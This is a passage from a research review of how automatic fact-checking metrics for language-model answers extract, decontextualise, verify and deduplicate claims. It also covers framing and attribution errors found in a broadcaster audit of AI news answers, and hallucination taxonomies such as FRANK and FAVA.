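Liu and colleagues then built VeriFact, which uses three language models to find incomplete and missing claims in SAFE's output and a further step to repair them. On answers chosen because SAFE had trouble with them, VeriFact covered 87.1% of the facts human annotators had listed, compared with 77.5% for SAFE and 60.0% for FActScore. Only 22.5% of VeriFact's claims were incomplete, compared with 56.7% for SAFE and 70.4% for FActScore. SAFE's 56.7% doesn't contradict the 12.68% above, because GPT-4o made these judgements and the answers were unusually hard. An extra pass for omissions therefore helps, and a similar pass could be used to find presuppositions and asides specifically.

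Estimates of how many claims a tool misses also depend heavily on who or what does the checking. Wan and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to search for claims that VeriScore had missed. It found between 9.5 and 18.7 missing claims for every 100 extracted, depending on which model had written the answers. That is far fewer than Metropolitansky and Larson's result would suggest, but the answers were different, and a model searching a long answer for omissions may overlook some itself. Gemini attributed most of the omissions to relevance checks, but it was given only the question, the answer and the extracted claims, so its explanation was a guess.

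Wan and colleagues also had people correct the claim lists that their tool, FaStFact, produced for 400 answers. On average, the annotators left 14.8 claims per answer unchanged, revised 0.9, removed 1.2 and added 2.2. The added claims made up about 12% of the corrected list. Since the annotators started from the tool's list, they may have missed some of the same claims the tool missed.

### Decontextualising claims

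A checker can't verify a claim like "He returned in September" without knowing who "he" is. Decontextualisation adds the missing names, dates and circumstances, but each added detail can itself be wrong.

Wanner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a made-up biography of the film director Quentin Tarantino, in which the same mistake gives a sentence three different scores depending on how it is processed. The sentence reads "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." Splitting it gives three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential. Only the claim about the 1930s is wrong, so the sentence scores 67%. After decontextualisation, all three claims mention the 1930s and are wrong, so the score is 0%. If a program rewrites the sentence before splitting it, it gets four claims, of which one is wrong, and the score is 75%.

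The wrong year in the penicillin answer could spread in the same way. Suppose a program rewrites claims 1, 2 and 4 of the original list so that each describes Fleming as the man "who returned to his London laboratory in September 1929". If the verifier rejects every claim that contains the wrong year, the only supported claim is that Florey's team turned penicillin into a drug. Factual precision falls from 50% to 12.5%, and even the correct answer to the user's question counts as an error. If the verifier ignores the relative clause, precision stays at 50%.

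Wanner and colleagues tested splitting and rewriting in different orders on the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 language models. With the original FActScore verifier, the average score was 33.0% when a program only split the claims, 46.0% when it split and then rewrote them, and 44.6% when it rewrote first.

Rewriting can spread errors, but the scores went up, mainly because it also removes false alarms. In the version that uses DnD, about 16% of claims changed from unsupported to supported after rewriting, and about 3% changed the other way. Nearly half of the changes to "supported" involved replacing a pronoun. For instance, the checker rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted it once "She" became "Susan Sarandon".

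Copied errors can therefore explain at most those 3% of changes, although a copied error could also keep a claim unsupported when a proper name would otherwise have made it supported. In biographies, at least, rewriting seems to correct more verdicts than it makes wrong. This conclusion is tentative because the verdicts were automated and no human judged which ones were right.

To stop added information from affecting the verdict, Wanner and colleagues proposed DnDScore, in which the verifier judges the short version of a claim and uses the long version only as context. Scores rose further, up to 61.5% for the version that rewrites before it splits. The same biographies therefore score from 33% to 61.5%, depending on how the programs split, rewrite and verify. Under DnDScore, a wrong year in the added context should no longer make other claims fail. It counts as an error only if the year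 has its own claim, so complete extraction matters even more.

Claims with too little context can also be misjudged. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a podcast about electric vehicles on which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. The bare claim "John Smith supports government regulations" could look false if he opposes regulation in other fields. They suggest that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict, so they had a language model rewrite each claim with as much context as possible and checked whether the verdict changed. Their results, added together, show that between 11.5% and 13.5% of claims got a different verdict in the fuller version, depending on the tool and the search engine.

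The share was higher in Liu and colleagues' data because they looked only at claims that needed repair. When annotators completed those claims, 24.9% of the verdicts changed. The number of supported claims fell sharply and the number of contradicted claims rose. A claim without its qualifications is often easier to support than what the answer said, so dropping them can make the answer look more accurate than it is.

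### Verifying claims

Some tools keep several details in one claim. FaStFact follows VeriScore's guidelines, under which a claim should describe a single event or state together with its necessary modifiers, such as time and place. "Howard Florey's team at Cambridge later turned penicillin into a drug" could therefore remain a single claim. The verifier would then have to detect that the university is wrong even though the rest is right.

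One of Wanner and colleagues' examples shows that this can fail. Their program rewrote the claim "Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family" by adding the clause "who is a sibling of Prince Carl Philip". The verifier had rejected the short claim but accepted the long one. Wanner and colleagues present this as a success, because there have been several Prince Daniels and the added clause shows which one is meant. But the Swedish Prince Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law, having married his sister, Crown Princess Victoria. The verifier therefore accepted a sentence with a true main clause and a false relative clause, which Syrett and Koev's students rarely did.

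In another example the verifier did react to an aside. It accepted the claim that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career, but rejected a version that added "also known as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui", the name of a different wrestler. Two examples are too few to show how often verifiers overlook asides, but they do show that a verifier can overlook one or react to it.

When Metropolitansky and Larson reused SAFE's verification prompt, they added an instruction to treat a statement as unsupported if any part of it is unsupported. They report that this made the language model better at judging claims with several pieces of information, but they give no figure for the improvement.

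Kim and Misra's experiment offers a possible explanation for such lapses. They tested ten language models of up to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, on dialogues in which a reply could address either the main clause of a sentence or its subordinate part. The models preferred replies to the main clause. However, continuing a conversation is a different task from comparing a claim with a source, and people also tend to respond to the main clause without necessarily believing the rest. The result therefore only suggests a weakness to test for in verifiers.

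Presuppositions cause a further problem for verifiers that turn a claim into questions. Given the sentence about Fleming's regret, a program might generate the question "Why did Fleming regret that he had never published the finding?" This assumes that he never published, and a search for the answer might never test that assumption. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) proposes breaking claims down into questions that are free of such assumptions. Here, that would mean asking "Did Fleming publish the finding?" before asking how he felt about it. This could catch the error even if the extraction stage had left the presupposition inside the claim about regret, but not if the whole clause had been lost earlier.

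The evidence a verifier receives also affects how it judges side details. According to Wan and colleagues, many tools give it only search-result snippets, which averaged 24 words in their data, compared with about 7,000 for full web pages. A snippet about penicillin probably names Fleming, but it may not mention when he came back from holiday. A false year for his return would then count as unsupported, just like a true detail that the snippet left out.

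FaStFact therefore retrieves passages from whole pages, but it skips the search for claims that seem easy. The model that extracts a claim $x$ also gives it a label $y$, such as "supported", from memory. FaStFact accepts a definite label without a search if the model's confidence

$$C = P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

is above a chosen threshold. Here $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the label. This saves time and money. The risk is that a model can be confidently wrong, and if the same model or a close relative wrote "Cambridge" in the first place, it might confirm its own mistake. Overall, FaStFact's verdicts matched those of human annotators in 85.3% of cases, or 92.9% if different kinds of "not supported" count as the same. Wan and colleagues do not report separate figures for main points and asides.

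### Removing duplicates

Splitting each sentence into claims separately produces a lot of repetition. In the answer about a priori knowledge, Wan and colleagues considered 39 of SAFE's 57 claims faulty, many of them because they repeated another claim. That answer is probably not typical, but duplicates are a general problem. They can also inflate a model's score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *CORE* that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive statements can reach a factual precision of over 80% while conveying almost no information.

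Their remedy, Core, selects a subset of claims before verification. Each claim $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ and a variable $x_i$, which is 1 if the claim stays and 0 if it goes. Core then looks for the selection that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1$$

for every pair of claims in which one entails the other (that is, one cannot be true unless the other is). In other words, Core never keeps two claims if checking one would settle the other. A further condition ensures that enough of the selected claims follow from the original text.

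The choice of weights determines whether Core keeps details. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, who was the Command Module Pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969. A splitter may produce four versions of this claim, from the full statement with the date down to "Michael Collins was a pilot". Each entails the next, so Core keeps only one. With equal weights it may keep any of them, and if it keeps a version without the date, a wrong date would go unchecked.

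The alternative is to weight claims by how informative they are:

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

$H$ is a set of statements that are trivially true for the topic, such as "this person exists", and $P(c \mid H)$ is the probability of the claim $c$ given those statements. Less predictable claims get more weight. The full claim about Collins is the least predictable, so Core keeps it along with its date. In the penicillin answer, Core should likewise keep the dated claim if a splitter produces both "Fleming returned to his laboratory" and "Fleming returned to his laboratory in September 1929". The informative weights are therefore the better choice for studying backgrounded errors.

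Core would also remove one case of double counting. "Fleming regretted that he had never published" entails that he never published, so Core would keep only one of claims 5 and 6 in the penicillin list, provided it detects the entailment. It would also keep only one of "Fleming discovered penicillin" and the longer claim that he discovered it after mould killed bacteria. Six claims would remain, three of them unsupported. The score would still be 50%, but the number of errors would fall from four to three, which is the number the answer contains. With informative weights, Core would probably keep the claim about regret because it is more specific, and the list would then have no separate claim about publication.

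Scores on real biographies were similarly stable. When Wanner and colleagues applied Core to their claims before using the FActScore verifier, it removed between 38% and 52% of them, but the average scores fell by less than four points. For claims that a program had only split, the score went from 33.0% to 32.3%. Multiplying the unsupported share by the average number of claims gives roughly 29 unsupported claims per biography before filtering and 16 afterwards. Anyone counting errors, or working out what share of them is backgrounded, needs to know whether someone removed the duplicates first, and can hardly tell from the average score.

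### The case for splitting every clause

In principle, if a program splits an answer finely enough, it shouldn't matter where in a sentence an error was. Once the program has split the penicillin answer, no claim in the list is in the background. "Florey's team was at Cambridge" has its own line and counts as much as the name of the discoverer.

This argument has some support in semantic theory. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), Wanner, Ebner and others based a splitting method partly on neo-Davidsonian semantics, which analyses a sentence as a series of separate statements about an event. The clause about Fleming's return becomes

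$$\exists e\,[\text{returning}(e) \wedge \text{agent}(e, \text{Fleming}) \wedge \text{goal}(e, \text{laboratory}) \wedge \text{time}(e, \text{September 1929})]$$

In words, there was an event $e$, it was a return, Fleming was the one who returned, he returned to the laboratory, and it happened in September 1929. The year is a separate statement with the same status as the others, and the formula is the same whether the sentence gives the year in a main clause or a relative clause.

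Splitters often extract details in subordinate clauses as separate claims. When a sentence about Liam Neeson's role in *Schindler's List* described the film as "directed by Steven Spielberg", all the methods that Wanner and colleagues compared extracted a separate claim that Spielberg directed it. Claimify's prompt also contains examples in which a relative clause becomes a separate claim. The wrong year and the wrong university therefore probably have a good chance of appearing in the list of claims.

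The false presupposition is a harder case, even in theory. An analysis of "Fleming regretted that he had never published" along the same lines is

$$\exists e\,[\text{regretting}(e) \wedge \text{experiencer}(e, \text{Fleming}) \wedge \text{content}(e, p)]$$

where $p$ stands for the claim that he never published. The formula states that $p$ is what Fleming regretted, but it does not state $p$. Splitting it at every "and" will never produce $p$ as a separate claim. A splitter needs additional knowledge about "regret" to get there, and the verdict on Einstein's recognition shows that careful researchers may treat such a claim as a mistake.

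The coverage results are another reason for doubt. DnD had the highest coverage in Metropolitansky and Larson's test and still missed 7.8% of the verifiable elements. If those were spread evenly over main points and background, backgrounded errors would be no harder to catch than others. But they need not be. Overall coverage $R$ is an average,

$$R = b R_B + (1-b) R_M$$

where $b$ is the share of elements that are backgrounded, $R_B$ is the coverage of backgrounded elements and $R_M$ the coverage of the rest. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 40% of the elements are backgrounded and a tool never misses any of the others. DnD's 92.2% would then mean that it covers only 80.5% of the backgrounded elements. For Claimify, with 87.6% overall, the figure would be 69%. The published totals are compatible with these values and with no difference at all.

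Finer splitting also introduces errors. DnD produced more than twice as many claims as Claimify, and about one in nine of DnD's claims did not follow from the source text. An error in such a claim comes from the splitter, not the answer. The comparison by Wanner, Ebner and others shows the same problem. According to Metropolitansky and Larson's summary, the source text supported between 86% and 98% of the claims, depending on the splitting method.

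Decomposition also has no obvious stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York could eventually yield the claim "California exists". Such claims are often presuppositions too, and nearly all are true. If a program added "Fleming had a laboratory", "There was mould", "There was a culture dish" and "Florey had a team" to the penicillin list, the score would rise as much as if the answer had gained four true details. The backgrounded claims would also look more accurate, because the same three errors would be spread over more of them.

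A perfect splitter would make sure that the wrong university counts as an error, but "Florey's team was at Cambridge" would look the same on its list whether the answer mentioned Cambridge in passing or devoted a sentence to it. Someone has to go back to the original sentence to find out which. That is fairly easy with Claimify, SAFE and VeriScore, which extract claims one sentence at a time. It is harder with FaStFact, which can take in a whole answer at once. Wan and colleagues found that chunks of 28 sentences or more gave the closest match to the number of claims that human annotators would extract, so the setting that works best for counting claims also makes it hardest to trace each claim to its original sentence.

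## Errors in framing, attribution and the links between claims

An answer can mislead its reader even if every claim in it is true. Suppose a model had written this about penicillin:

> Howard Florey and Ernst Chain started work on penicillin at Oxford. Alexander Fleming published his findings on it.

Fleming's paper came out in 1929, ten years before the Oxford team began work, but many readers would infer from the passage that he published after they had started. A tool that checks claims one by one would still rate the passage as fully correct, because each sentence is true on its own.

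Several kinds of error may belong to no single claim:

- An attribution error names the wrong speaker or source for a statement, or presents somebody's opinion as a fact.
- A link error states a wrong cause, order or contrast between two statements that are each true.
- A framing error arises when the selection or arrangement of true statements implies something false.

The penicillin passage contains a framing error because it only implies the wrong order. If its second sentence had begun with "Afterwards", the passage would have stated that order, and the error would be a link error.

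### "According to X, P"

In 2025 the AI assistant Perplexity told journalists at Czech Radio, "According to Czech Radio, surrogacy is prohibited by law in the Czech Republic." Czech law neither prohibits surrogacy nor expressly permits it, and Perplexity did not link to any Czech Radio report on the subject. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit of news answers by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union.

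The sentence makes one statement about the law and another about what Czech Radio reported. "According to X, P" conveys both P and "X said P", and a decomposer can extract either or both. Researchers have made different choices. The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) treat "X says P" as a checkable fact about what X said, even if P is speculative. *CREDENCE* (2026) likewise tells the decomposer to keep the reporting verb, so that a reported intention isn't presented as something that happened.

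The annotators for *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) removed phrases such as "The video shows". They recorded the evidence for each claim separately, as a timestamp, which kept the source that would be lost if a tool simply deleted the phrase. *Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (2023), a method for breaking up complex sentences, keeps both the statement and its attribution but labels the statement "core" and the attribution "context", on the grounds that the statement is more meaningful than the fact that somebody made it.

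These choices lead to different verdicts on the same sentence:

| Facts | Tool extracts P | Tool extracts "X said P" | Tool extracts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| P is true, X said it | Supported | Supported | 2 of 2 supported |
| P is true, X did not say it | Supported | Unsupported | 1 of 2 supported |
| P is false, X said it | Unsupported | Supported | 1 of 2 supported |
| P is false, X did not say it | Unsupported | Unsupported | 0 of 2 supported |

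In one of the audit's mixed cases, Microsoft's Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis showing that climate change had increased the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles. The claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. If the claim is right, a tool that extracts only P finds no error.

Copilot also told Radio-Canada that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's account, but Copilot did not mention the White House. According to the journalist who rated the answer, several economists had refuted the claim. If Copilot had added "according to the White House", a tool that extracts claims in the form "X said P" would have found no error, but a reader who trusted the White House would still have formed a false belief.

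When a sentence attributes a statement to someone, extracting both the statement and the attribution as claims is the safest choice, but the score doesn't show which one failed. If the sentence scores 1 of 2, a reader may believe something false, or may believe something true but credit the wrong person. If both claims fail, one invented sentence counts as two errors. For counting errors, it is better to count the sentence once and note which part was wrong.

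Answers can also attribute an opinion to the wrong person. ChatGPT attributed a description of the Ukraine minerals deal as "balanced and fair" to Volodymyr Zelensky, but the speaker was his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Whether the deal is fair is a matter of opinion, so a tool can catch this error only if the claim it checks includes who said it.

Assistants sometimes present an opinion as fact without naming the speaker. Copilot stated that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, which was the view of a politician, Alexandr Vondra, in an interview. Under the rules in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, "Vondra says that NATO membership provides the best guarantees" is a checkable claim, but the tool leaves out general opinions with no speaker. An assistant that drops the speaker's name could therefore remove the sentence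 from the count instead of getting a lower score.

Koev's small survey suggested that a wrong attribution isn't necessarily background information. But someone who asks whether surrogacy is legal will probably look up the law rather than search Czech Radio's archive to check the attribution.

### Links between true claims

To check "A because B", a tool needs three claims: A, B, and the claim that B caused A. The prompt in *CREDENCE* produces only A and B. It splits "A but B" and "A so B" in the same way, so it discards contrasts and consequences too. A prompt in *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, includes the assumption that a whole claim is supported if the source supports every component. Omitting the link makes this assumption unsafe, because a source can support both A and B without supporting the link between them.

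Real answers contain false links between claims. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Copilot implied that the dispute over the gesture had caused his resignation as an adviser to President Trump. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation "following" the exoneration of Peter Sullivan. Sullivan was exonerated and there is a new investigation, but it began while his appeal was still under way. A BBC journalist called the error materially unfair to the police, since it suggests that they waited for the court. A splitter that returned only "Peter Sullivan was exonerated" and "Merseyside Police reopened the investigation" would miss this error.

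A false contrast is harder to check because "but" doesn't state a particular relation that a checker could look up. For example, "Fleming published his findings in 1929, but Florey's team turned penicillin into a drug" suggests that the publication had little to do with the drug. This is wrong, because Chain came across Fleming's article before proposing the work.

Liu and colleagues argue that decomposition works for text with a simple structure, such as a biography, but often misses facts that depend on several sentences. In the answer about gold prices, for instance, SAFE extracted no claim for the causal relation expressed by the word "making". Their annotators found an average of 1.24 missing relations of time or cause per answer, compared with 24.5 extracted claims. VeriFact's extra pass for omissions reduced the number missing by 37%.

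The sample was small (the averages imply about 18 answers and 23 missing relations), but the figures still show that links count for little in a score that gives every claim equal weight. If a model got all of these relations wrong and everything else right, adding them to the list would lower its score only from 100% to about 95%.

### Testing metrics on rearranged events

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested whether metrics detect when events are presented in a misleading order. Its test set, MontageLie, is based on 1,303 summaries of literary texts and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into a chronological list of events. A program shuffled the list, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new summary from it, adding one event at a time as if each had happened after the one before.

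Putting the same events in a different order can change the story. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy before they break up, and she later goes out with John. In the shuffled version, the outing comes first and seems to provoke the violence.

Zheng and colleagues measured the amount of shuffling as the fraction of event pairs in the wrong order:

$$\text{ShuffleD} = \frac{\text{number of reversed pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

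where $n$ is the number of events. Take five events from the history of penicillin: Fleming returns from holiday, notices the mould, publishes his findings, Florey and Chain start work, and patients receive the drug. Swapping the third and fourth reverses one pair out of ten, so ShuffleD is 0.1. This falls within the hardest of the four levels in the test, which runs from 0.05 to 0.15. At the easiest level, 80% to 90% of the pairs are reversed.

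Two annotators, one of them an author, checked 200 of the shuffled summaries. Depending on the level, they judged that the meaning had changed in 96% to 100% of cases and that the events were intact in 98% to 100%.

The next table reports AUC-ROC, the chance that a metric scores a correct summary above a misleading one. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Metric | What it looks at | Average | Hardest level |
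|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Single claims | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| ROUGE-2 | Word pairs shared with the source | 54.7% | 54.6% |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore | Single claims and the order of events | 65.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, and slightly worse than a program that counts matching pairs of words. It gave high scores to both correct and misleading summaries. Using a more capable language model with FActScore would probably not change this much, because FActScore adds up verdicts on separate claims, and the sum is the same regardless of their order. But current models would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, when reading the whole text.

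DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own metric. It separates events from descriptions, which have no place in time, and combines them as

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

Here $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the fractions of events and descriptions that the source supports, $\alpha$ is the fraction of claims that are events, and $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the ShuffleD of the supported events. In the penicillin story with one swap, all five events are true and there are no descriptions, so the score is $1 \times 1 \times 0.9 = 90\%$. A metric that ignores order would give 100%.

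The improvement over FActScore is large, but DoveScore outperformed GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text by only one percentage point on average, and did worse at the hardest level. DoveScore also penalises every reversed pair equally, so swapping two unrelated events lowers the score as much as a swap that shifts the blame for violence onto the victim.

These results may not carry over fully to answers from language models. Stories from novels and television rarely come with dates, so the reader has to rely on the order of telling. In an answer about history, a date can correct the wrong impression. The penicillin passage at the start of this section wouldn't mislead anyone if it gave the years 1939 and 1929. Because the researchers shuffled the events on purpose, MontageLie also doesn't measure how often models make such errors by themselves. Such errors could plausibly arise when models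 combine sources. The Finnish broadcaster Yle, which took part in the news audit, observed that assistants often combine articles from different dates into a misleading sequence.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang, 2024) gives more direct evidence of a related error, in which language models mix up facts about different people or things with the same name. A made-up example is "John Smith helped to found Jamestown and later led Britain's Labour Party." Each half is true of a John Smith, but the two men were born more than 300 years apart. For four widely used open models, a version of FActScore designed to catch such mixtures gave scores more than 10% lower than the original did. That version is meant for ambiguous names, so the effect on ordinary answers is probably smaller.

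### What journalists found in news answers

The EBU and BBC audit counted problems with sourcing, opinion and context separately from inaccuracy. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from what audiences had searched for, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's sources where possible.

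Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. For each type of problem, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

| Type of problem | Answers with significant issues | Lowest and highest rate among broadcasters |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 26% to 67% |
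| Sourcing | 31% | 14% to 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% to 40% |
| Context | 14% | 4% to 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% to 17% |
| Editorialising | 6% | 2% to 15% |

The rate for editorialising (adding value judgements that the cited source did not contain) covers only the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's content. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations, including attribution to the wrong speaker.

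The categories only partly match the kinds of error defined above. Link errors have no separate row, because the journalists counted wrong relations between events as inaccuracies. The sourcing figure includes attribution errors, but also answers that gave no link, as 42% of Gemini's did. A narrower measure counts only answers with incorrect or unverifiable phrases such as "sources such as RTBF say". The journalists noted these in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The prompt may have encouraged these phrases, since it asked for a particular broadcaster's sources and Gemini could appear to comply just by naming the broadcaster.

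An answer could also have several problems at once, so the percentages in the table can't be added together. The published counts add up to 2,133 ratings of "significant issues" across about 1,220 answers, an average of 1.75 per problematic answer.

Between about 1% and 25% of answers in the audit had no significant inaccuracy but still misled through missing context, editorialising or opinion presented as fact. The published totals don't allow a narrower estimate. The lower limit comes from Copilot, which had 157 answers with significant context problems and at most 132 with significant inaccuracies, so at least 25 of its answers, or about 1% of all answers in the audit, had a context problem without a significant inaccuracy. The upper limit is the difference between the 45% of all answers with any significant issue and the 20% with a significant inaccuracy.

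A similar BBC study from half a year earlier allows a rough comparison over time for the BBC's own questions. Significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25% of answers, context problems from 22% to 13%, and opinions presented as facts from 12% to 3%. The two rounds used different questions and partly different versions of the assistants. Still, it seems that a fall in one kind of error can't be used to measure a fall in another.

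These findings all describe systems that companies have since replaced; ChatGPT, for example, was running on GPT-4o. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing its 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

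Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes a smaller test in which the journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy asked seven chatbots every day for a month for the main news in Québec. ChatGPT wrote that one incident had "reignited the debate on road safety in rural areas", but Roy found no such debate in the source article and knew of none. This kind of error is easy to overlook because the word "reignited" presupposes an earlier debate without directly stating that there was one.

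### Is framing a factual error?

One could object that framing is a matter of judgement. Every answer leaves things out, and two careful people may disagree about what a reader needs to know, so a metric that counts missing context as an error may measure the rater's opinions. The rate of context problems was six times as high at one broadcaster as at another, which seems to support this objection.

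But the rate of inaccuracies also varied by a factor of five between broadcasters. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, in its own language, so we would expect some variation in any category. The differences don't show that context is much harder to judge than accuracy. In the MontageLie study, the two annotators also agreed completely on whether rearranging a summary had changed its meaning, although they checked their agreement on only five sets of texts and could compare each summary with the original.

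A stricter criterion would make framing easier to judge. Several people read the model's answer without seeing the source, then respond to a factual question about its subject. The answer contains a framing error if most of them give the same wrong response, the source contradicts it, and they stop giving it once someone adds or moves true statements without correcting any existing claim. Raters would then identify a false belief that the text produces instead of deciding what a reader ought to know.

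For example, one ChatGPT answer reported that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. If asked how many events climate change had *not* intensified, many readers of the answer would probably say 194, but the source supports at most four. Adding "of the 29 that researchers could investigate" should remove the false belief, so the answer would meet the criterion.

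In this case a strict checker might also find an ordinary error. ChatGPT called all 219 events "analyzed", which is false if the word means that researchers had investigated each one in detail. A splitter that dropped this adjective would leave only true claims.

Other complaints in the audit would not meet the criterion. A Belgian journalist objected to Copilot's description of the spread of bird flu as "worrying", because it caused anxiety without explaining the risk. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected to ChatGPT's phrase "positive developments" in an answer about climate policy. Both may be fair criticisms of a news report, but neither the journalist nor NOS identified a false belief that the wording would give a reader.

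The criterion does not settle every dispute. An expert and a newcomer may draw different conclusions from the same text, so the result depends on who reads it. "Most of them" is an arbitrary threshold, and whoever writes the factual question can influence the replies. The criterion is also of little help when sources disagree, as with "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" For that question, 40% of the answers had significant issues even without counting sourcing, compared with 9% for the question of how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

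Framing errors also complicate the share of errors that are backgrounded, because they often can't be located in any one sentence. If annotators found 100 errors in single claims, 30 of them backgrounded, and another 20 framing errors, the share would be 30% without the framing errors and 25% with them. The number of backgrounded errors would be the same in both cases, so it makes sense to report framing errors separately.

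## What hallucination taxonomies record about an error's place

Annotators who apply a hallucination taxonomy look for errors in a set of texts and assign each one a type, and researchers report how common each type is. Unlike a factual precision score, this breakdown describes individual errors, so it might also show how many are backgrounded, depending on how the taxonomy distinguishes its types.

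The penicillin answer is a simple test of whether a taxonomy records an error's place. Its three errors (the year of Fleming's return, the location of Florey's team and the presupposition that Fleming never published) are all backgrounded. If a taxonomy recorded this, the three would share a label that errors in main points don't get.

### FRANK: parts of an event

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had people label the errors in 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles. Their main error types come from frame semantics, a theory that describes a statement as a predicate, such as "approve", and its participants. Core participants are essential to the meaning, while non-core elements, such as time and place, add description.

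Suppose an article reports that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary of it could contain these errors:

- A predicate error gets the event itself wrong, for example by claiming that the FDA rejected the vaccine.
- An entity error gets a core participant or one of its attributes wrong, for example by naming a COVID-19 vaccine instead.
- A circumstance error gets the time, place or manner wrong, for example by dating the approval to 2014.

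FRANK also has two types for the connections between statements. In a coreference error, a pronoun or similar expression refers to the wrong thing or to nothing. In a discourse link error, the summary gives the wrong order, cause or other relation. The remaining types cover information not in the article, sentences too ungrammatical to understand, and anything else.

Circumstance errors are an imperfect substitute for backgrounded errors, because "non-core" only means that the event would make sense without the detail. If a user asks when Fleming discovered penicillin, a wrong year in the reply is a circumstance error even though the year is the main point.

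Other types of error can be backgrounded too. The three backgrounded errors in the penicillin answer get three different labels. The wrong year is a circumstance error, and the wrong university is an entity error because it is an attribute of the team that did the work. The claim that Fleming never published is probably a predicate error, since Pagnoni and colleagues put negated sentences in that category when they planted errors to check their annotators.

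Circumstance errors made up 13% of the errors in the summaries, compared with 36% for entity errors and 27% for information that was not in the article. The shares add up to more than 100% because annotators could give a sentence several labels. The summarisation systems date from 2021 or earlier, so these figures are of historical interest. Even for those systems, the 13% does not estimate the share of errors that were backgrounded.

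Pagnoni and colleagues recorded an error's location only by sentence. In a pilot study they had people rate whole summaries, but they rejected this method partly because it would not show where in a summary an error was. Their annotators instead chose error types for each sentence, so anyone who wants to know whether an error was backgrounded would have to reread the sentence and work out which words were wrong.

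### FAVA: kinds of repair

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, adapted this approach to chatbot answers, which usually have no source article to check against. Their taxonomy goes with FAVA, a language model they trained to mark errors and suggest corrections. They first separate statements that evidence from the web contradicts from statements that it can't confirm. The contradicted statements then fall into three types, depending on the repair they need:

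- In an entity error, changing a single name, number or date makes the sentence correct.
- In a relation error, a verb, preposition or adjective is wrong.
- In a sentence error, the whole statement is wrong and no small edit can fix it.

Statements that can't be confirmed are invented (about something that does not exist), subjective or unverifiable.

Mishra and colleagues applied these types to 600 answers from ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama 2, all now several generations old. Entity errors made up 42.7% of the errors in ChatGPT's answers, 48.6% in the smaller Llama model's and 55.7% in the larger one's.

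The label "entity error" does not show whether an error was in a detail or in the main point, so this is not evidence that about half of the errors were in details. The paper's example of an entity error is a wrong birth date for the footballer Lionel Messi. A user may have asked when Messi was born, or the model may have put the date in brackets after his name in an answer about his career. FRANK's example of a circumstance error is also a wrong date, that of the vaccine's approval, and its label doesn't show whether the date was the main point either. The labels differ because "entity" describes the edit that would repair the sentence, while "circumstance" describes the part of the event that is wrong.

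In the penicillin answer, the wrong year and the wrong university are both entity errors. The presupposition is harder to classify, but it is probably a sentence error, because deleting "never" produces "Fleming regretted that he had published the finding", which is no better supported than the original. The paper's example of a sentence error is similar: "Messi was never captain for Argentina football team."

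FAVA's annotators marked each error's type and the exact words that were wrong, called spans. The spans make it much easier to find out whether an error was backgrounded. However, the automatic scoring checks only whether each sentence contains an error of a given type, because Mishra and colleagues consider the spans subjective. If the first sentence of the penicillin answer had also put Fleming's laboratory in Paris, the sentence would still count once under entity errors.

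### FActScore: kinds of evidence

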